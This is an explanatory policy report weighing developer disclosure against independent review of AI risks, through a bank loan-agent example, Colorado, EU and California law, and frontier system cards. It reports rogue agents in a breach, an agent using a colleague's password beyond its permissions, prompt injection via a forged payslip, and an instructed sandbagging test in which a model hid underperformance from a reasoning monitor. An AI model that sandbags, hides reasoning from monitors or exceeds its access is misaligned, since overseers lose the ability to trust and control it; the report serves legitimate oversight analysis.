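# Can developer disclosure to deployers replace independent pre-deployment review of AI risks?

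## What are disclosure and independent review, and what would replacing one with the other mean?

Developer disclosure and independent review are two ways of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. A developer is the organisation that builds an AI system and supplies it to others. Disclosure is written information about the system's risks and limits that the developer gives to business customers, regulators or the public. Independent review is testing or checking by a government body or outside organisation that does not answer to the developer. A review is pre-deployment if it happens before people outside the developer can use the system.

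Lawmakers wrote most disclosure duties for automated decision tools, software that helps firms decide whom to hire or lend to. The debate over independent review is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two now overlap because firms have begun to buy decision tools that run on frontier models, so a single purchase can carry the risks of both.

### A bank buys an agent

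Suppose a bank buys an agent from a software company to help with loan applications. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This one reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements, works out what the applicant can afford, and recommends that a member of staff approve or refuse the loan. An AI laboratory trained the model inside the agent, and the software company pays to use it. The model can also write computer code, discuss virology and do many other things the bank doesn't need.

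The laboratory developed the model and the software company developed the agent, so both are developers. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The applicant is an affected person, someone whom the system can harm but who did not choose it and may not know that it exists. Affected people need not be customers. If the agent got out of the bank's network and broke into another company's, that company would be affected too. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, mentions a similar case, in which rogue agents developed by OpenAI played a part in a breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

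Real purchases are arranged in much the same way. According to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026), the financial technology company FIS developed and owns an agent for money-laundering investigations, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models and has Amalgamated Bank as a first deployer. FIS lists credit decisions as a use for later agents. iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes* describes agents at the Australian bank Westpac that extract figures from the payslips of home loan and credit card applicants and check them against bank policy. Bankers review the output.

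### What the developer and the deployer write

The first of the three most important documents is the instructions for use, which come with the product. They describe what the agent is for, what data it needs, how accurate it was in the developer's tests, where it tends to fail and what staff should watch. In the example, the developer might warn the bank not to rely on the agent for self-employed applicants, who have no payslips. The European Union and Colorado have passed laws requiring this kind of information for some systems.

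An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may harm in a given use and how to prevent that harm. The deployer usually writes it because the deployer knows how the system will be used. The bank would ask whether the agent turns down older applicants more often than their finances justify, and what happens to an applicant who disputes a refusal. But the bank did not build the agent, so it has to rely on what the software company has told it for much of the assessment.

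A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the document the laboratory publishes with the model to describe its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. It covers the model in general, not its use in lending. It is where developers usually report on dangerous capabilities, abilities that could enable severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make biological weapons.

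Disclosure documents have different readers. In its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that purchasers need to know what they are buying, users need to know what they are consuming, and the subjects of AI, including workers and the public, need to know how others are applying it. A bank's technology officer can use a table of error rates, but most rejected applicants can't. For this reason, NTIA wanted disclosures to suit their audience, including through plain language.

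### What outsiders can check

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In a capability evaluation, for example, an outside tester might give the developer's model a series of hacking tasks on a practice network and record how many it completes. In an audit, the auditor compares the developer's claims, records and practices with a stated standard. NTIA thought auditors should ask, among other things, whether the system is fit for its intended or likely use, whether its controls and performance are as claimed, and whether the data behind it are of adequate quality and origin. Government testing is evaluation by a public body. It is particularly useful where the relevant knowledge is secret, as with some weapons, because a private developer may lack both the data and the expertise.

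The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that the large AI developers set up. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) identifies three functions of outside assessments.

In *confirmation*, an assessor checks whether the developer's tests were sound. The assessor may rerun the tests, most often where a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold. Another form is to examine a test's design, such as whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In a third form, the assessor checks the reasoning that leads from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Each form can miss problems. An assessor who reviews only the design will miss mistakes that show up only when somebody runs the test, and one who relies on documents will miss safeguards that don't work as the developer intended.

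*Robustness* means that outsiders bring their own methods. The Forum's examples are METR, a research organisation that uses its own sets of tasks to measure how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not give it. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the safeguards as a criminal would, for instance through a long conversation that gradually wears down the model's refusals.

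*Supplementation* means bringing in expertise the developer lacks, as when a developer without biosecurity specialists hires some to design a test. The Frontier Model Forum describes this work as extending the developer's capacity more than evaluating its claims, so it is not independent review in the sense used here, even if the system card names the specialists. The Forum also allows staff from a separate team inside the company to do the open-ended testing. However well they do it, this is not independent review either, because they answer to the developer.

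The Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. That reason is fair, although developers also have an interest in keeping control of the testing. It does not settle the reverse question of whether publishing the internal work would make outside assessments unnecessary.

A bank also has a supervisor, but supervising the bank is different from reviewing the model. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework in November 2026 for judging how banks use generative and agentic AI (AI that produces content or acts on its own). The framework filled a gap left by OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance issued that April, which covers the validation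 of products that banks buy from outside but excludes generative and agentic AI. The framework adds no new requirements. Examiners can ask what an AI agent can access and how the bank would shut it down, which is a separate matter from whether the laboratory tested its model properly.

### Known harm and foreseeable harm

Disclosure laws generally require developers to disclose only the harms they know of or could reasonably foresee. This wording has a long history in the law of negligence, under which people pay for harm that their carelessness causes. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) quotes the classic 1881 statement by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, which contains both standards: the law excuses people who cause harm only where they "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen" it. A harm is *known* if the developer did foresee it, as shown by a test result,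 a complaint or an internal message. It is *reasonably foreseeable* if a reasonable developer in the same position, taking due care, would have anticipated it, whether or not this one did.

If the software company's own tests show that the agent misreads the payslips of part-time workers, that harm is known. If the company never tested part-time payslips, though any competent tester would have, the harm is still reasonably foreseeable, and the company is not excused by not knowing about it. But suppose the agent can't find a document and uses a colleague's password to fetch it from another department. Whether that was foreseeable depends largely on how one describes it. As Abungu points out, the injured party will describe the risk in general terms (agents sometimes exceed their permissions), while the defendant will describe the exact chain of events, which nobody had seen before.

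Most US state courts partly accept the general description, since they do not require the precise injury to have been foreseeable when they decide whether someone was careless. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker could owe a duty of care to people who had not bought the car from it. The loan applicant, who has no contract with either developer, is in a similar position. The same court set a limit on such duties in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), holding that a railway owed nothing to a bystander it could not have expected to endanger. The stranger whose network the agent attacks might have to show that *Palsgraf* does not rule out their claim. State courts still differ on this point. Abungu would settle much of it in advance for physical and mental injuries, by having courts accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may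 injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

How much care is due depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what precautions are available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. A developer that has not tested its system has no good estimate of P.

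Rane (2026) builds on this difficulty in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. People predict one another's behaviour from shared experience, but this fails with AI, which makes mistakes no person would. One image classifier, for example, had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. The only way to learn what a model will do is to investigate it, so what is foreseeable depends on how thoroughly someone has investigated. The developer is best placed to do this but, in Rane's view, has little incentive to do it or to share what it finds. The "could have foreseen" half of the standard gives developers some reason to investigate, because a developer that fails to do so is still liable for what due care would have shown. But that liability arises only after an injury, and only if a court can work out what a proper test would have found. Rane's remedy uses both disclosure and outside testing.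 It includes a presumption that AI behaviour is unpredictable, which developers could rebut by publishing full analyses of their models' behaviour and showing that independent third parties had tested the models on realistic uses.

### Four tasks, and the test for replacement

Preventing a dangerous system from doing harm takes four tasks. The table shows them for one fault in the bank's agent: hidden instructions in a forged payslip can make the agent open other customers' records.

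| Task | What it means for the bank's agent | Who does it under disclosure alone | What independent review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering the risk | Someone finds the fault | The developers' own testers | Testers with other methods and no stake in the sale |
| Verifying the claim | Someone checks the statement that a new filter stops the attack | The bank, if it is able to | An evaluator or auditor who checks for everyone |
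| Deciding on use | Someone with authority allows, restricts or refuses use | The developers when they release, the bank when it buys | Evidence for that decision, or a veto where the law gives one |
| Informing users | Staff learn what the agent must not handle and when to overrule it | The developers, through their documents | Published findings that the developers did not write |

Doing one of these tasks does not accomplish the others. Amalgamated Bank expects the FIS agent to cut the time for its deeper money-laundering investigations by about 98%, but The Paypers notes that the bank reached this figure by comparing its present workflow with the agent's expected capabilities. The bank has therefore informed people of a number that nobody has yet measured in live use. Deciding whether to accept a risk is also a separate task. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*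 (2026) reports that guidance US regulators proposed in 2026 would let a bank accept some remaining risk from a supplier where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are few. That is sensible when the bank bears the loss, but the choice is less obviously the bank's to make when the loss falls on an applicant or a stranger.

In NTIA's view, disclosure is an input to independent evaluation, and both feed into consequences such as liability and regulation. After receiving more than 1,400 public comments, the agency concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessment and independent evaluation are both valuable, in different ways. A firm examining itself has better access to the relevant material and can act on what it finds, and NTIA conceded that internal methods were more mature at the time. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because firms may go easier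 on themselves than an outsider would and other fields had found outside checks on management to be necessary.

The software industry group BSA warned that if firms had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. BSA's members had an obvious interest in saying so, but NTIA acknowledged that the pressure could well be counterproductive. If so, a duty to disclose can lead developers to discover less about their own systems. NTIA recommended that agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems in some circumstances, and for some of those systems both before and after release. The recommendation, made in March 2024, did not bind developers, and it was tied to an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

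Disclosure can inform deployers, but it replaces independent review only if it also gets risks discovered, claims verified and decisions made. The fair comparison is with review as evaluators actually carry it out, with limited time and access. The answer may differ between harms. A bank can catch a misread payslip by calculating the income itself, but it has no similar check on the underlying model's ability to break into computers, and a loan officer would have no reason to look for that ability.

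## What must developers tell deployers?

The software company and the laboratory that supply the bank's loan agent owe different information to different people. Colorado and the European Union (EU) require the software company to tell the bank about the agent. The EU also requires the laboratory to tell the software company about the model, and California requires it to tell the public. The laws also address different harms. Colorado's legislators worried about unfair decisions on loans and jobs, and California's about catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon. The EU has separate rules for each kind of harm.

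### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about someone's access to lending, work, housing, health care, education, insurance, legal services or essential government services.

The act required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, race, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. The duty applied if the agent turned down older applicants who could afford their loans, but not if it sent an applicant's payslips to a stranger. If a developer followed the act's documentation rules, a court would presume that it had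 taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

Under the documentation rules, the software company in the example would have had to give the bank a statement of the agent's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, a summary of its training data, and a description of its limitations, including any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination. The company would also have had to explain how it had tested the agent before selling it, what it had done about bias in the data, and how staff should use and monitor the agent. Developers could leave out trade secrets and anything that would put their own security at risk.

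The bank needed all this for its impact assessment, which it had to complete when it deployed the agent, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The act required developers to supply the necessary material as far as feasible, through model cards or similar documents. But the assessment had to contain only what the bank reasonably knew or could obtain. If the software company had overlooked a bias against older applicants, the bank could probably have overlooked it too and still complied.

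When discrimination came to light later, a developer also had 90 days to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination to the attorney general and to every deployer or other developer it knew to have the system. The 90 days ran from the day its own testing showed that the deployed system had caused discrimination, or probably had, or from the day a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. In both cases the system was already in use. If a developer found a bias before its first sale, it had to include it in the documents for buyers but didn't have to tell the attorney general unless he asked.

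The act let the attorney general demand and evaluate the documents that developers gave buyers, and developers had 90 days to hand them over. It did not require outside testing. It did encourage developers to look for violations, by giving them a defence against enforcement if they found and fixed the violation through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing. To use this defence, a developer also had to follow a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but its own staff could do all of this work.

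### What Colorado dropped and kept

The 2024 act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that industry criticised the act, attempts to amend it stalled, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, which drafted a replacement. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

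The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and produces scores, recommendations or other output that people use to make decisions about an individual. The act covers ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision, as a credit agent's recommendation to refuse a loan normally would. It excludes anti-money-laundering controls, so it does not cover an agent like the one FIS sells for money-laundering investigations. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health-privacy law are also largely exempt, except when they use ADMT in employment decisions.

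Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the legislature removed: the duty of reasonable care, the deployer's risk management programme, the annual impact assessment, the 90-day report to the attorney general, and the defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations. The law firm advises clients to keep any testing programme they had built to qualify for that defence, although the statute no longer offers it. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements.

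From 1 January 2027 the software company must still give the bank:

- a general statement of the agent's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data that trained it, as far as the company knows them
- its known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which the bank should not use it
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review of its output
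- whatever the bank reasonably needs to explain an adverse decision to an applicant

The company must tell the bank if it withholds any of the information in the last item. It must also report material updates within a reasonable time and keep records for at least three years.

Most importantly, the list now covers only what the developer knows, whereas the 2024 act also covered limitations that were "reasonably foreseeable". If the software company never tested part-time workers' payslips, leaving out that fault would have breached its duty under the 2024 wording, but the 2026 wording doesn't require the company to disclose it. A company that tests thoroughly has to write a longer list of faults than a competitor that hardly tests, and buyers may prefer the shorter list. This further weakens the incentive to investigate, which Rane already thought too weak.

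Part of the foreseeability standard survives in the rule on updates, which requires a developer to report an update if it knows "or reasonably should know" that the update is likely to change the agent's performance in a way that matters for its intended use. The new list is also broader than the old duty of care in one respect, because it does not limit "known risks" to discrimination. If the software company knew about the forged-payslip attack, it would have to tell the bank. In theory, the same words could cover a dangerous capability in the underlying model, but only if the software company knew about it.

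The laboratory may not owe the bank anything. The act counts the maker of a component as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in covered ADMT, and exempts a maker whose component ends up in such a system without its actual knowledge. A laboratory that sells general access to its model could claim not to know, though one that helps a software company build a lending product could hardly do so. The 2024 act made developers give their documents to deployers and "other developers", whereas the 2026 act mentions only deployers. On its face, the 2026 act therefore does not require the laboratory to give documents to the software company, even though most knowledge of the model would have to pass between them.

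### Liability, penalties and checking in Colorado

Discrimination law gives developers a separate reason to be careful. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and a court would divide the fault between developer and deployer. The 2026 act makes the developer liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. It also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one party's discrimination to the other. Arnold & Porter conclude that a developer's record of intended and inappropriate uses will be critical to its defence.

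This helps disclosure up to a point, because a developer gains by warning the bank against uses the developer knows are unsafe. But the developer also gains by excluding many uses, whether or not it has evidence about them, because each exclusion can shift liability to the bank. A bank that receives forty exclusions may struggle to tell which ones are based on failed tests and which ones a lawyer added as a precaution.

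A breach of the documentation duty is a deceptive trade practice, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation according to Arnold & Porter. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty. Until 2030, he must first give the developer 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, but he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. Neither the bank nor the applicant can sue over a missing document alone.

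Nobody has to check the documents before the bank relies on them. The 2026 act drops the attorney general's express power to call for and evaluate developers' documentation, though he keeps his general powers to investigate under the state's consumer protection law. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the fiscal year ending June 2027, assuming the act would require 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That person would help write the rules and then cover the first six months of enforcement. The department can bring in other staff for a serious case, but it is unlikely to read many developers' documents unless someone complains.

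### Rules, a lawsuit and a federal objection

The statute left much of the detail to the attorney general, whose office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. Ogletree (2026) reports that one question for the rule-makers was whether to specify what developers must disclose about known limitations. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft extended duties to midstream developers, such as a company that builds a product on another company's tool, which could help close the gap between laboratory and software company. A revised draft followed on 6 October, after more than sixty comments. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that under the revised draft, companies that integrate or supply the technology must support the flow of information, while the business making the decision keeps its own duties as deployer.

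In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or for a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind later enforcement decisions and that the office had not defined the phrase. The objection is reasonable. The promise should also worry deployers, because a developer that carelessly fails to disclose a known fault may not have acted intentionally.

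The department adopted the rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they become final 20 days after publication and cover debt collection and loan servicing as well as lending. A business that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged the 2024 act in federal court under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the US Department of Justice sought to join on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off, and the court made this binding in an order quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The order bars him from starting enforcement, or even an investigation,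 over violations of either act that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Read literally, this means a developer that withholds a known risk during that period could escape action altogether, rather than just face it later.

Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) states that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to file that request, so the deadline is about 17 December. The company may decide not to file. The new act drops many of the provisions that xAI attacked, and EPIC thought this might leave little for the court to decide.

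The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, raised a different objection in a proposed policy statement of July 2026, arguing that federal law may override Colorado's new act as well as the old one. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasons that liability for discrimination pressures developers to alter their models' outputs, and that altering them may breach the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A proposed statement does not bind a court. Even if the FTC were right, the duty to give deployers documents might survive, because the argument concerns the act's liability provisions.

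In practice, the 2024 act never took effect. Jones Walker call it a statute that "will never take effect", and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented". Read literally, however, the statutes put the 2024 act's duties in force for six months, because that act was due to start on 30 June 2026 and most of the 2026 act, including the repeal of the 2024 act, starts on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law even cited the 2024 act as one source of its rule-making power in the August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). But the court order covers the 2024 act too, and no deployer appears to have received documents because of that act.

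### The European Union's instructions for use

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which calls the developer a *provider*, lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 13 would therefore require the software company to give a European bank instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

The instructions must state the agent's intended purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider found in testing, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the bank uses the agent as intended or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Where appropriate, they must give the agent's performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain how staff should interpret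 and oversee its output, what maintenance it needs, and which changes the provider has already planned.

This duty is wider than the one either of Colorado's acts imposed. It covers leaks of payslips as well as discrimination, since EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. It also covers foreseeable circumstances, so the software company could not excuse its silence about part-time payslips by saying it never ran the test. The duty still concerns the agent as a product with an intended purpose. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse, but a lending company would be unlikely to expect its customers to use a loan agent to design a pathogen.

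Article 27 requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank would have to write one, but an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool would not. The assessment describes how and how often the bank will use the agent, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It also covers who will oversee the agent and what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

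The bank must take the provider's instructions into account when it identifies those harms, and in similar cases it can reuse the provider's existing assessment. It then sends the results to a national authority. Article 27 does not require the bank to test the agent, so an error in the instructions can pass into the assessment and appear to the authority to have been confirmed by two organisations.

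These duties have not started. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement that May to delay parts of the AI Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as lending and hiring, and the later one to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Colorado's narrower duty will start eleven months before the earlier EU date.

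When Article 13 applies, a provider that breaches it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider of a lending agent carries out the conformity assessment itself before sale, and national authorities can investigate later. The act's list of maximum fines does not include Article 27, so the penalty for failing to do the assessment that article requires depends on national law.

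### What the laboratory must tell the software company

The software company can warn the bank only about what it knows, and much of that has to come from the laboratory. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, here the laboratory, to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

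The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable-use policy, and its release date and licence. The documentation must also cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

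A software engineer would find most of that useful, but Annex XII has no entry for test results, bias, resistance to attack or dangerous capabilities. A software company could argue that it can't have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. That argument seems sound, but the laboratory could answer that it has supplied every listed item and that the article protects its trade secrets.

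The EU requires developers to document the missing information for regulators, not deployers. Annex XI sets out the technical file that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. For models with "systemic risk", a class meant to cover the most capable ones, the file must describe the developer's evaluations and their results, along with any adversarial testing. Developers of these models can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with their safety duties. A regulator can learn that a model is good at breaking into networks, while the software company that builds on it receives the context length and the licence terms. This arrangement means that Article 53(1)(b) can do little to inform deployers about dangerous capabilities, though there is a case for it, since detailed results on weapons or hacking could help an attacker.

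### California's report to the public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers. The law requires developers to publish information on the web for the general public, but no one has to send it to a deployer such as a bank.

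Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. A system card that contains this information meets these requirements.

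A developer that used no evaluators can comply with the item on evaluators by saying so. Developers that did use them need not disclose what the evaluators could see, how long they had or whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions. The safety framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which at least makes a change of practice visible.

"Catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. If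 the agent broke into one neighbouring company and did $20 million of damage, that incident would fall below the threshold. The definition also excludes discrimination against loan applicants.

SB 53 addresses false statements more directly than the other laws do. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule, or fails to publish a required document, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Developers may redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years.

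The law does not require an outside check on whether the summaries are accurate. It does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. The attorney general may therefore have a source inside the company, which matters because readers of the published summary can't see the tests behind it.

### The duties compared

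The laws differ most in which harms they cover. Recipients can do nearly the same things with the information under each law, and none of these duties gives them a right to test the developer's claims.

| Duty | Addressee | Risks covered | Who checks accuracy | Penalty for a false or missing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act: documents and 90-day notice (replaced) | Deployers and other developers; the notice also went to the attorney general | Known or foreseeable discrimination; the documents also covered other limitations | Attorney general, on request | Up to $20,000 per violation, never enforced |
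| Colorado's 2026 act: documents and update notices, from 1 January 2027 | Deployers | Known risks of decision tools, including discrimination | Attorney general, with no routine check | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to correct it |
| EU Article 13: instructions for use, from 2 December 2027 for lending and hiring | Deployers | Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination | For lending, the provider before sale and national authorities afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
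| EU Article 27: assessment that the deployer writes, from the same date | National authority | Harm to the people whom the use affects, including discrimination | National authority receives the results but need not verify them | Depends on national law |
| EU Article 53(1)(b): model documentation, since 2 August 2025 | Companies building on the model | Capabilities and limitations in general; no listed item on discrimination or dangerous capabilities | AI Office, which may investigate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
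| California's SB 53: transparency report, since 1 January 2026 | The public | Catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities; discrimination is outside it | Attorney general, with no routine check | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

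## What do system cards reveal about dangerous capabilities?

Some system cards contain far more than California's law requires. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models, for example, runs to 124 pages. To judge whether a model is dangerous, a reader has to work out how the developer got from the card's test scores to the decision to release the model.

### From a threat to a release decision

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta turn test results into safety claims in eight release documents. The stronger documents let an outsider reconstruct the links between the capability tested, the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision. The weaker ones gave a polished conclusion without enough information about the rule or test conditions behind it.

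Most of these links are visible in the biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out with the model on 3 September. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The threat is a novice who tries to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI assumes that one of the main things such a person lacks is laboratory skill, especially the practical know-how that written protocols leave out.
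2. One test of that skill consists of 322 questions about virology experiments, written by specialists for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The model has to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones.
3. The threshold is 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reach. Astra scored 55.78%.
4. Astra passed the thresholds on three of four such tests, so OpenAI applies the safeguards for its "High" risk level. These include training the model to refuse, automated monitors that block dangerous answers, and bans for suspicious accounts.
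5. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

A reader can question any of these steps. Troubleshooting questions may be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, and a more cautious reader might set the threshold at the experts' average, which was 22.1%. Results can also depend on how refusals are scored. On a set of 60 questions about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the 80% threshold, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI publishes both figures, so readers can see the difference.

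The last two steps are harder to follow. OpenAI says its published account of the safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. That report informed the decision to release Astra, so the public can examine the test scores more closely than the reasons for the decision.

Low scores are also less reliable than high ones. OpenAI warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or longer runs might reveal more. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told Astra to hide the sandbagging, and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from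 GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbagged in its real tests, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and two weapons thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and assessed it against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

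Anthropic has changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. The threshold used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on ConductAtlas's account the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace them.

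Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 because it found the model broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as reaching the threshold, according to the summary of the card on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore added safeguards, including classifiers, which are automated filters that detect and block dangerous requests as they come in. Anthropic does not claim in the summary to have shown that Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1. If the model does not reach it, the likely downside is that some legitimate researchers meet unnecessary refusals.

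An error about CB-2 could be more serious. Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users and had already placed below the threshold. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 had the same weaknesses. It struggled to come up with new ideas, and it sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific mistakes that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. The company still restricts access to biology research that could be used for harm as well as good, which gives some protection if the conclusion is wrong.

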